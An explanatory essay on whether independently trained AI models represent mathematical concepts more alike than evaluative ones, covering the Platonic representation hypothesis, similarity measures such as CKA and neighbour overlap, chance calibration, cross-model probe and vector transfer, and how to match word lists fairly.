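# Do independently trained AI models agree more on mathematics than on values?

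## The claim and why mathematics might differ from values

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to represent the same inputs in similar ways internally. Researchers have studied it since the mid-2010s, first in networks that process images and later in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of that work analyzes all concepts together, even though they differ in kind. "Prime number" has an exact definition that everyone accepts, but people disagree about evaluative concepts such as "cruel", "beautiful" and "rude", which they use to judge whether something is good, right, beautiful or socially acceptable.

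One might expect independently trained models to be more alike in how they represent mathematics than in how they represent values. This matters for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because some researchers hope that any capable learner will form much the same concepts as humans ("natural abstractions"), perhaps including human values. No published experiment appears to compare matched sets of mathematical and evaluative concepts across language models, so any judgment of the claim has to rely on partial evidence and arguments.

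### What a representation is

A neural network turns each input into numbers. When a language model processes the word "dog", each of the thousands of artificial neurons in a layer, or processing stage, takes on some level of activation. The ordered list of these levels is a vector, which is the model's representation of "dog" at that layer. Within one model, two inputs count as similar when their vectors point in similar directions.

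Comparing the raw numbers of two networks doesn't show whether they represent things the same way, because the first neuron of one network need not play the same role as the first neuron of the other. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each network has only two neurons. Network A has dog at (0.9, 0.1), wolf at (0.8, 0.3) and jellyfish at (−0.2, 0.9). Network B has dog at (−0.1, 0.9), wolf at (−0.3, 0.8) and jellyfish at (−0.9, −0.2). No entry matches, but the inner products do. The inner product of two points is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For dog and wolf it is 0.75 in both networks, and for dog and jellyfish it is −0.09 in both. They match because network B is network A rotated by 90 degrees, and rotating a set of points doesn't change the relations among them.

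*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) builds its definitions on this fact. A representation is a function f that assigns a vector to each input. Its kernel, K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, is the full table of inner products between those vectors. Alignment between two models measures how alike their kernels are. The AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky calls this "the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Real networks never match as neatly as the toy pair. Two networks may both put "dog" far from "jellyfish" but differ on whether it is closer to "cat" or to "wolf".

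### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The present debate goes back to the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. The shadows correspond to the data used to train a network, such as photographs and sentences.

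Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by how well each handled new tasks, and found that the strong models represented images more alike than the weak ones did. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and counted how many of a picture's nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with a great deal left to explain.

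Huh and colleagues hypothesize that three pressures make the representations in different networks converge. First, every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations will work for a thousand tasks than for ten. Second, if a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to reach it, whereas two small networks may each reach a different, slightly worse one. Size alone, though, could also let every network find its own needlessly complicated solution. The third pressure, a bias towards simplicity, counters this. It comes partly from penalties that engineers add to training and partly from the way deep networks learn even without them.

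They also derive a result for an idealised world. Suppose each event leaves exactly one observation in every medium, with nothing lost, and a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. Under mild conditions the best such network has a kernel equal, up to a constant, to

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance alone would produce. These probabilities belong to the underlying events, so a network trained on pictures and a network trained on text end up with the same kernel.

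The derivation fails when a medium loses information. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. This limits only comparisons between pictures and text, since two language models can both receive the sentence as input. What people write about loyalty or cruelty is part of the world that produces text, and moral words have co-occurrence statistics just as number words do. The hypothesis on its own therefore gives no reason to expect less convergence on values than on mathematics.

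Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores can rise with network size alone. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the models still agreed about close neighbours, or "who is near whom", as Maria Brbić put it in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026). Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that image and text models share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can erase a real trend, and they regard global convergence as an open question. For mathematics and values, the concern about detail matters most, because two models could agree on the broad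 division of acts into good and bad but disagree on every finer distinction.

### What "agreement" and "independent" mean

Agreement between models can mean similar geometry, but it can also mean that one model can use another's concepts. Engineers test for this with model stitching. They run an input through the early layers of one network, convert the result with a simple fitted map, and feed it into the later layers of a second network to see whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues cite a case in which an encoder trained on English text worked with a decoder trained on French without a fitted map. Agreement can also mean that models give the same verdicts, such as the same answer to a sum or the same judgement on whether a lie was wrong.

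Any of these can hold without the others. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that two networks may contain the same features in different numbers of copies. A linear map then converts one network's features into the other's, yet common scores for overall geometry can differ greatly. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies in which networks behaved compatibly although their internal representations did not align. Representations can also match while behavior differs. Two models might place euthanasia at the same point between mercy and killing, yet one might call it permissible and the other not, because they turn that representation into an answer differently.

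Representing a moral concept also differs from acting on it. A language model needs some representation of cruelty to predict a villain's next line well, and so does a filter that blocks cruel messages. Two models could share a concept of cruelty, and relate it to other concepts in the same way, while one writes cruel things on request and the other refuses. Arithmetic has a milder form of this gap, since a model can represent two numbers and still add them incorrectly.

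Independently trained models share no weights, but they can still learn from the same text. Each network starts from its own random numbers and goes through its own training, often at a different company. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a mathematical training set, notes that recent language models draw extensively on Common Crawl, a web archive of more than 300 billion documents. Quanta Magazine explains that when strong models trained on the same data look alike, they may just have got better at capturing the quirks of that data. Similarity between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they reflect a shared world, and similarity between models trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, is better evidence still. The picture-and-text comparison is hard to run for mathematics or values, because photographs don't show abstract things such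 as prime numbers and duties.

### Why mathematics might converge more

The argument for a difference rests on the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins set out in 2024 while asking why artificial networks come to resemble brains. According to this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of ordinary scenes into a thousand categories, and those few probably have some internal mechanisms in common. Huh and colleagues describe the same idea as pressure from many tasks.

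Yamins and Nayebi have since proved a formal version. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by m, the smallest number of neurons there whose nonlinear response (roughly, their switching on and off) any network must use to solve the task. Suppose two networks solve the task, and linear maps translate one exactly into the other at this layer and the next. If the first network has d neurons at this layer, then at least a fraction m/d of them have an exact counterpart in the second network, apart from a change of scale, so if the task needs all d neurons, all of them have counterparts. A further theorem extends agreement from the last layer back to the earlier ones.

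The backward theorem assumes that networks have no redundant units and that training avoids certain rare settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi leave testing both assumptions to future work. In transformers, the design nearly all language models use, the neuron-by-neuron match also fails for the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, although the looser, linear kind of agreement still holds there. Yamins and Nayebi also cite experiments by Ann Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across training runs, even as the weights grew more different.

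The claim about mathematics needs two more premises. The first is that arithmetic has few correct procedures. Every sound textbook gives 56 for 7 × 8, and a network that has to add numbers of any length cannot rely on memorised answers, so it must handle carrying somehow. The second is that values are not constrained in this way. Texts from different countries, religions and generations contradict one another about euthanasia, modesty and modern architecture, so a network could represent values in any of several ways and predict the text about equally well.

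Both premises are open to doubt. A problem with one correct answer can have many correct procedures, just as different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. A language model is also constrained where people disagree, because it is trained to predict text, whoever wrote it. To predict what a bishop and a libertarian columnist will each write about euthanasia, a model has to represent both positions and who tends to hold them. That pattern of opinion is noisier than the times table, but it is still a fact about the text.

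The principle also doesn't clearly apply to a comparison between mathematics and ethics. In its simplest exact statement, task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Neither mathematics nor ethics is harder than the other in this sense, because skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi compare whole networks on a single task, and do not rank parts of a network by subject. Contravariance therefore makes the claim plausible but does not imply it.

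### Why values might converge as much

The opposing argument starts from the fact that language models learn concepts from the contexts in which words appear. On this view, what matters is how often a concept comes up and how regular its contexts are, not whether it has an agreed definition.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue that the twelve months lie on a circle in many language models because how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. January stands to March, for example, as June does to August. They prove that this regularity produces the circle in word-embedding models, which assign one vector to each word, and their predictions also fit large language models. The geometry persists even after deleting every sentence in which two months occur together.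 Calendar months are largely a human convention, and nothing in the mechanism seems to require an exact subject. The mechanism may therefore apply to values too, but this is an inference, because Karkada and colleagues did not study moral words.

Evaluative words do show strong regularities. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compares Americans' ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with the positions of the same words along corresponding directions in Google's Gemma 3 models. Three dimensions captured 40 to 55 per cent of the variation, compared with about 11 per cent if the scales had been unrelated. The bad–good scale contributed most to the first dimension in all three model sizes, as it did in the human ratings. The correlations among scales in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had a correlation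 of 0.82 with those in the survey. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

Psychologists had found the same good–bad dimension in many countries since the 1950s. People can therefore disagree about which things are good while judging them on the same dimension, and models trained on their writing could inherit that dimension. But Kozlowski and colleagues compared each model with human ratings, not with the other models. They also examined only the starting vectors for words, before the model takes context into account.

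Mathematics is also scarce on the web, which might limit how much models agree on it. According to *Nemotron-CC-Math*, mathematical content makes up less than 1 per cent of Common Crawl. This scarcity affects topics like algebraic topology but hardly affects counting, because plain numbers turn up everywhere, in prices, dates and scores. Developers also build collections like Nemotron-CC-Math, at 133 billion tokens (word fragments), to make up for the shortage. Moral talk, too, is rarer than people think. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023), people estimated on average that 21.5 per cent of their conversation touched on morality, but the share was 4.7 per cent of snippets in recordings of daily life and 2.2 per cent of posts on Facebook. These figures are not directly comparable with a share of web documents. Much of what two models share about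 advanced mathematics may also be notation, such as the convention of using ε for a small quantity.

Regular vocabulary does not guarantee a sensible arrangement of moral concepts, either. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compares the directions that 23 models give to opposed moral categories. Sanctity and degradation pointed in opposing directions in all 23 models, but authority and subversion pointed in similar directions in 21, as did care and harm in 18. If anything, the models converged on an arrangement that few people would endorse.

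*Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) uses the contravariance principle in the opposite direction, combining it with the Platonic hypothesis to argue that models converge on beauty. It reports that photographs classed as beautiful produced more similar representations across vision models than unattractive photographs did. Because the same principle can support opposite rankings of subjects, we have to measure which subjects models agree on more.

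### What each side predicts

If the structure of the subject drives convergence, two models should represent mathematical concepts more similarly than evaluative ones, provided the lists of concepts are well matched and chance similarity is subtracted. The gap should widen as models improve at mathematics, and it should persist when the models are trained on different text. For example, a model trained on Chinese newspapers and one trained on American web forums should still represent numbers similarly but differ on filial duty.

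If the statistics of text drive convergence, similarity between models should depend on a word's frequency and the regularity of its use, whatever the subject. Representations of "good" and "cruel" should be about as similar across models as those of "seven" and "twelve", and all four should be more similar than those of terms from a specialised branch of algebra. Any difference in similarity between mathematical and value words should disappear when the two groups are matched for frequency and regularity. Models trained on different text should diverge on any concept that appears in different contexts, including mathematical ones.

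A mixed result is quite possible, in which models share a coarse good–bad dimension but differ in where they place particular acts along it, while agreeing on numbers at both the coarse and the detailed level. The fact that models give the same answer to a multiplication problem but different answers about euthanasia cannot settle the question. Both sides expect this, and two models can give different verdicts even when their representations match.

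## Measuring whether two models represent concepts alike

To compare how two language models represent a set of concepts, researchers run the same inputs through both, record the vectors each produces, compute a similarity score and compare it with the score expected by chance. Every step involves a choice, some of which can make the models' representations look more alike on one subject than on another when they aren't.

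### From a list of concepts to two tables of numbers

Both models must receive the same list of inputs in the same order. For mathematics, the list might contain number words or short statements about shapes. For values, it might contain words like "cruel" or one-sentence descriptions of acts. Single words are often ambiguous. For example, "right" can mean a direction or morally correct, and "odd" can mean strange or not divisible by two. Short sentences make the meaning clearer, but they bring in other words, whose representations mix with that of the concept under study.

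A language model splits each input into tokens and computes a vector for every token at every layer. For each model, the researcher reduces the vectors in a layer to one per input, usually by averaging over the tokens or taking the vector at one chosen token. Stacking these vectors gives each model a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The two tables have the same number of rows, n, but can have different numbers of columns, since one model may have 2,048 neurons in a layer and the other 4,096.

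Researchers then normally centre each table by subtracting the average row from every row, so that an offset common to all inputs doesn't swamp the differences among them. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that centring the vectors and rescaling them to equal length raised similarity for every pair of models they compared. Such details can change the result. When Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values before rescaling, as in the original Platonic study, the larger BLOOMZ models resembled vision models more than the smaller ones did. When they rescaled without clipping, the larger models resembled vision models less than the smaller ones did.

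The researcher also has to choose which layers to compare. If one model has 32 layers and the other has 40, there are 1,280 possible pairs. Bangachev and colleagues chose in advance a layer halfway through each language model. Huh and colleagues instead computed the score for every pair of layers and reported the highest. This allows for models that reach the same representation at different depths, but the highest of 1,280 scores will be fairly high by chance even if the models have nothing in common.

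### Four similarity scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' kernels, the tables of inner products between inputs. Write K_A(i, j) for the inner product of inputs i and j in model A after centring, and K_B(i, j) for the same quantity in model B. In its linear form,

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √( Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)² ),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other. It stays the same if someone rotates all of a model's vectors or enlarges them by a common factor, but it changes if they stretch the vectors along one direction only. Since the formula adds up products, the inputs furthest from the average have the most influence.

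Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on the closest inputs. Let N_A(i) be the k inputs nearest to input i in model A, and N_B(i) the k nearest in model B. Then

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

which is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common. Exact distances make no difference to it, and neither does the arrangement of anything outside the neighbourhoods.

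Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, starts from the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs. The researcher ranks the pairs from closest to furthest in each model and correlates the two rankings:

RSA = corr( rank D_A, rank D_B ),

where D_A and D_B are the two lists of distances. Distant pairs count as much as close ones, but only their order matters. Squaring every distance in one model would leave the score unchanged.

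Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) tolerates the largest differences in coordinates. It keeps only the directions along which each model's inputs vary most. Among these it finds a direction in model A and a direction in model B along which the inputs line up as closely as possible, with correlation ρ₁, then a second pair of directions unrelated to the first, with correlation ρ₂, and so on. The score is the average,

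SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ) / r.

Rotating, stretching or skewing the retained directions doesn't change the SVCCA score. Suppose the difference between good and bad accounts for most of the variation among moral words in one model but only a little in the other. The pair could still get the maximum SVCCA score, provided that difference is among the directions retained in both models. Their CKA score would be lower.

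### Four items, four answers

A toy example shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose each model represents each of four items, a, b, c and d, by a single number. Model A places them at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and model B places them at 0, 1, 7 and 3, so the models differ only in that the values for c and d are swapped.

This example uses only the nearest neighbour of each of four items, a, b, c and d. In model A, a and b are each other's nearest neighbours, the nearest neighbour of c is b, and the nearest neighbour of d is c. In model B, a and b are again each other's nearest neighbours, but the nearest neighbour of c is d, and the nearest neighbour of d is b. Two of the four neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.5.

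To compute CKA, we subtract the average position, 2.75, from each number. This gives −2.75, −1.75, 0.25 and 4.25 for model A, and −2.75, −1.75, 4.25 and 0.25 for model B. The products of matching entries add up to 12.75, and the squares of each model's entries add up to 28.75. With one number per item, CKA is the square of the ratio of these sums, (12.75 / 28.75)², or about 0.20.

The chance level of each score is its average over all 24 ways of assigning model B's four positions to the four items.

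| Measure | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| One-neighbour overlap | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Linear CKA | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| RSA | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| SVCCA | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The two models agree more than chance would predict on the neighbour score, and slightly less than chance on every other score. The neighbour overlap is raised by a and b, which are close together in both models. CKA depends heavily on the item far out at 7, which is a different item in each model. Two language models could show the same pattern on values if both placed "kind" next to "generous" but each placed a different act at the extreme.

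The overlap of 0.5 is still weak evidence, because 11 of the 24 possible orders produce an overlap at least that high. Four items are too few to support a conclusion.

Two models can therefore have high neighbour overlap and low CKA. Shi and colleagues formalise this by ordering the measures from strict to loose. Two models that match on all distances must also match on neighbours, but models can share every neighbour and still differ in their distances. This can happen through a smooth distortion, in which one model exaggerates large distances but keeps all distances in the same order. Across 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, Shi and colleagues found that such a distortion typically explained about 0.1% of the mismatch in distances, or less. The mismatch came mostly from differences in which distances were larger.

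### What counts as chance

Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffling in the toy case into a general method. They leave model A's table alone and shuffle the rows of model B's table, so that "dog" in one model might meet "Tuesday" in the other, then recompute the score. They do this at least 200 times and take as the threshold, τ, the value that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

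s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

For example, a raw CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the score is a maximum over layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the maximum again, so the threshold accounts for the chance of finding a high score by searching many layers.

The correction matters most for CKA, because its chance level rises with the width of the network. When a layer has many more neurons than there are inputs, unrelated vectors are almost all at right angles to one another. This happens in both models, so their kernels look alike whether or not the models represent concepts alike. In simulations with unrelated random vectors, raw CKA approached 0.8 at the greatest widths, while neighbour overlap, whose chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, stayed below 0.1. CKA also rises with width when the vectors come from random, untrained networks that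 receive the same inputs.

Lists of concepts tend to be short, which makes the problem worse. With 200 moral words and a layer of 4,096 neurons, there are about 20 neurons per input. The most extreme case in the reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues had 8 neurons per input.

That reanalysis compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 pictures and their captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both measures after calibration. However, a form of CKA that responds mainly to short distances then showed no similarity, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are.

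### The dispute over the maximum

Shi and colleagues think the lost trend may come from calibrating a maximum over layers. They start from a formula for the chance level of CKA, averaged over all shuffles:

chance CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1).

The participation ratio P is roughly the number of directions over which a model spreads the inputs at a given layer. In the toy case, all the inputs lie on a line, so P is 1 in both models and the chance level is 1/3, as in the table.

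In a real network, P varies from layer to layer, so each pair of layers has its own chance level. The threshold for the maximum score is set by the pair with the highest chance level, but the highest actual score may come from a different pair with a much lower chance level. As models grow, the highest chance level can rise faster than the highest score. Calibration then turns a rising trend into a flat or falling one, even though the similarity at any given layer may still be rising.

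They tested this on four families of language models, measuring how CKA with vision models changes with the language model's size. A trend of 1 means the score rises with every increase in size. Calibrating the maximum lowered the trend from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1. The trend stayed strong only in Pythia (0.93 before calibration and 0.89 after), where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. When they fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families.

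This is a good reason to distrust the lost trend, but it doesn't establish the opposite trend. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately, before taking the maximum, would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but this reversed it too, to −0.88.

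The two groups' results also conflict on a version of CKA that subtracts the chance part by formula. Gröger and colleagues report that its trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, whereas Shi and colleagues found that calibration moved it by no more than 0.06 in any family. This may be partly because Gröger and colleagues computed the trend across several pooled families, ranking the models by performance, while Shi and colleagues looked at size within each family. It is therefore unsettled whether global similarity grows as models improve. Both groups found that calibration leaves the trend in neighbour overlap nearly intact.

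Part of this dispute does not apply when comparing mathematics with values. If the researcher runs both lists through the same two models and compares the same layers, width and depth are equal for the two subjects, but the spread of the inputs may differ. Suppose that 200 number words occupy about 5 directions in each model and 200 moral words occupy about 30. By the formula above, chance CKA would be 5/199, or 0.03, for the number words and 30/199, or 0.15, for the moral words. The moral words would start with a higher score for reasons unrelated to shared content. Chance overlap would be the same for both lists, which is a reason to prefer overlap here.

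The lists also need to be equally long. Shi and colleagues measured ten-neighbour overlap between vision and language models on nested sets of captioned pictures. As the sets grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, at least partly because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a larger set, so the score reflects finer distinctions. But as a multiple of the chance level, the overlap rose from a little over two to about fourteen. Scores stayed comparable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set.

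Full shuffling treats all inputs as interchangeable, but Gröger and colleagues caution that grouped inputs call for restricted shuffles, for example within each group. Moral vocabulary splits into good words and bad words, and two models that agreed only on this split could easily show more agreement than they would after a full shuffle. To test whether they agreed on anything finer, a researcher could shuffle the good words only among themselves, and the bad words likewise.

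### Why neighbours can match when distances do not

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixture of local agreement and global disagreement. They model each vector as a sum of attributes plus noise:

f(x) = m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + … + noise.

Each a is a direction that stands for one attribute, such as "animal" or "made of metal", and each m is the strength with which the model represents that attribute in x. Only a few attributes apply to any one input. The input determines which ones apply, so they are the same for every model, but the directions and strengths depend on a model's design and training.

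If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, inputs that share many attributes will have a large inner product in any model, and so they will be neighbours. The exact size of the inner product depends on the strengths, which vary between models. On this account, two models could both represent cruelty as harmful, deliberate and blameworthy, and so place it near torture. If one of them gave more weight to "deliberate", the distance between cruelty and carelessness would still differ between the two models.

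The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to 24 models covering text, images or both. These networks rewrite each vector as a short list of active features, in this case 32 to 128 out of 16,384. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original vectors, as one would expect if the attributes are what models share. The gain was clearest between models that work in different media, and most of the exceptions were pairs in the same medium, so it is less certain how much the method would increase the overlap between two language models. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than leading systems have.

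The same account gives a different explanation of why wide networks score higher. Networks with more neurons can fit more directions at right angles to each other, so attributes interfere less and the representations become more alike. If that is right, some of the extra similarity between wide models is real.

The noise term matters most when comparing subjects. Bangachev and colleagues ordered common English words by frequency and measured ten-neighbour overlap in successive windows of 500 words. Overlap fell steadily as the words became rarer. The shortfall in overlap was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, so a word four times rarer has about twice the shortfall. Statisticians expect this pattern when errors come from having too few examples. The trend held for words that form a single token in every model, and for nouns, verbs and adjectives separately. Models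 could therefore appear to agree more on "seven" than on "sacrilege" just because people write "seven" more often.

### Moving a probe from one model to another

Tests of use check directly whether one model could use another's representations, which high similarity on any of these scores doesn't show. The researcher takes something that works in one model, transfers it to a second, and checks whether it still works.

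A probe is the simplest thing to transfer between models. It is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's vectors. Typically, it multiplies each entry in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A probe for wrongdoing, for instance, would learn its weights from vectors for acts that people had labelled wrong or acceptable.

Moving a probe from one network to another without any translation usually fails, and the two-neuron networks from the previous section show why. In network A, the first numbers for dog, wolf and jellyfish were 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2. A probe for "has four legs" could check whether the first number is above 0.5, and it would be right about all three animals. In network B, the rotated copy, the first numbers were −0.1, −0.3 and −0.9, so the same probe would classify none of the animals as four-legged, even though the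 CKA of the two networks is exactly 1. Rotating network B's vectors back makes the probe right about all three again.

Applying a probe trained on one model to another, without first mapping between their representations, tests whether the two models use the same coordinates. Separately trained networks have no reason to do so, and the test can't be run at all if their layers differ in width. Failure is therefore almost no evidence about whether the models share concepts. Success would be more surprising, and the most likely explanation would be a shared origin, as when two companies adapt the same base model.

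Shi and colleagues describe a general way that networks can represent inputs differently yet produce the same outputs. Suppose a network computes its output as W h(x), where h(x) is the representation of input x and W is a final table of weights. Replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹, where V is any reversible linear change of coordinates, leaves every output the same because the two changes cancel. Good performance on the task therefore can't determine which of these versions a network learns.

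The change V can stretch as well as rotate, so even distances may differ between networks that behave identically. In experiments with small linear networks, Shi and colleagues found that under ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely in their distances or neighbours at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. A mismatch between two models may therefore come from the training method rather than the subject.

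An alignment map removes the difference in coordinates before the test. The researcher runs a set of shared inputs through both models and fits a function that turns model B's vectors into model A's. The most restricted common choice is a rotation, which may include a reflection. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation Q that minimises the total squared difference between the table X of model A's vectors and the rotated table YQ of model B's. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ holds only stretching factors, then the best Q is VUᵀ. A general linear map can also stretch and skew, and a small neural network can fit nonlinear relationships.

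Giving the map more freedom makes the result harder to interpret. With more neurons than fitted inputs, a linear map can usually match any two tables exactly, even with the rows of one shuffled. A flexible map can also learn to compute the concept itself, and a good match then reflects the map more than the models. Researchers guard against this by testing on inputs left out of the fitting and by repeating the whole test with shuffled pairs.

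The inputs used to fit the map also matter. If a rotation fitted on ordinary encyclopedia text successfully transfers a probe for wrongdoing from one model to the other, wrongdoing must sit in much the same place relative to everything else in both models. A map fitted only on moral sentences would be a weaker test, since it could align the moral words and misplace the rest. Comparing mathematics with values this way calls for one map fitted on neutral material and a probe for each subject.

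A probe that works on the second model shows only that the information is in the expected place, and the model might never use it. Transferring an internal state or a steering vector is a stricter test, because the second model's later layers have to respond to it. Model stitching was an early test of this kind. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places. The combined network performed well, and the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

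### Plato's Key

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University, is the clearest test so far of whether one language model can use another's representations. In their example, the recipient model reads "The capital of Germany is" and would normally answer "Berlin". A second model, the donor, separately processes a text that mentions France. Cheng and colleagues translate the donor's vector at the word "France" and put it in place of the recipient's vector at "Germany". The transfer succeeds if the recipient then answers "Paris". They transfer only the representation of the country, so the recipient's own later layers still have to look up the capital.

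The translation has very little freedom. A donor vector z becomes

μ_B + s R (z − μ_A),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average vectors of the donor and the recipient, R is a Procrustes rotation and s is a single number that adjusts the overall scale. Cheng and colleagues fitted R and s on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers on a second set and measured success on a third, with no subject appearing in more than one set. The experiment covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. In all it used 8,800 facts of 16 types, such as capitals and the authors of books.

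The median transfer accuracy was 41 per cent, with individual pairs between 34 and 46 per cent. Replacing one vector often fails even within a single model. When Cheng and colleagues used the recipient's own vectors, for example replacing "Germany" with "France", the model gave the answer for the new concept, in this case "Paris", only 55 per cent of the time. The translated vectors were therefore about three quarters as accurate as the model's own. Controls with random or shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2 per cent, which rules out the possibility that almost any vector of the right size would work.

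More flexible maps seldom helped. Ridge regression, a general linear map with a penalty on large weights, beat the rotation in one pair out of 20 and did worse in 11. The counts were the same for a small trained neural network. Ridge regression with rescaled output beat the rotation in four pairs and did worse in three. If the models' geometries differed mainly by stretching or skewing, the general linear maps should have beaten the rotation more often. Chaining rotations to translate from one model to a second and then to a third kept a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of translating directly. A rotation restricted to the 256 directions of greatest variation in each model kept 74 per cent.

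A vector translated from the donor produced the right answer for 18 per cent of the facts that the recipient had stored but couldn't recall by itself. In those cases, the recipient's own representation of the subject had caused the failure.

These results show much more than a similarity score would, but they concern only factual recall. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, reads them as support for the whole hypothesis, but results about capitals and authors can't show that much. Except in the test of failed recall, Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models already recalled, so their main figure doesn't reflect differences in which facts the models can recall. Such facts also appear in similar wording across the web, and the models were probably trained on many of the same pages. All 12 are base models, which developers have not yet trained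 to act as assistants. Companies most deliberately shape how a model responds to moral questions during that later training.

The method would carry over to arithmetic fairly directly. A model that reads "The square root of 49 is" should answer 8 if it receives another model's vector for 64. Moral judgments may have no agreed answer to score against, so a transfer could instead count as successful when the recipient gives the same verdict as when it is asked about the swapped-in act directly. But if the only verdicts are "wrong" and "acceptable", a meaningless vector could produce the expected one about half the time. The controls would then score far above 2.2 per cent, and the test would need many more examples to show a difference.

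## Comparing mathematical and evaluative concepts fairly

A researcher testing whether models agree more on mathematics than on values needs a list of concepts for each, and the lists can differ in much more than subject. Number words, for example, unlike moral words, form a sequence that children recite. Any such difference could raise the agreement score for one list or lower it for the other.

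### Matching the two lists

Choosing the items in pairs removes many of these differences. For each evaluative word, the researcher looks for a mathematical word that appears about as often in a large sample of web text. Frequency is the first property to match because its effect, which Bangachev and colleagues measured, is the best documented. Raw counts overstate how often an ambiguous word is used in the intended sense. A count of "prime", for example, includes every "prime minister". Checking a few hundred sentences by hand would show which words to leave out.

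Concreteness may matter too. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares people's judgments of 40 words with several language models' vectors for the same words, and finds that the resemblance depends critically on how concrete the words are. The effect could be larger or smaller when two models are compared with each other. But matching mathematical and evaluative words for concreteness takes little effort, since both kinds vary in it. "Triangle" is more concrete than "integral", just as "slap" is more concrete than "injustice".

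The mathematical and evaluative items also need to appear in the same kind of sentence, such as "The number is prime" and "The remark is cruel". Otherwise the researcher might compare short, repetitive statements about numbers with long, varied descriptions of acts. The two lists should be equally long, and ideally their representations should vary along a similar number of directions in each model, because both properties affect the score expected by chance.

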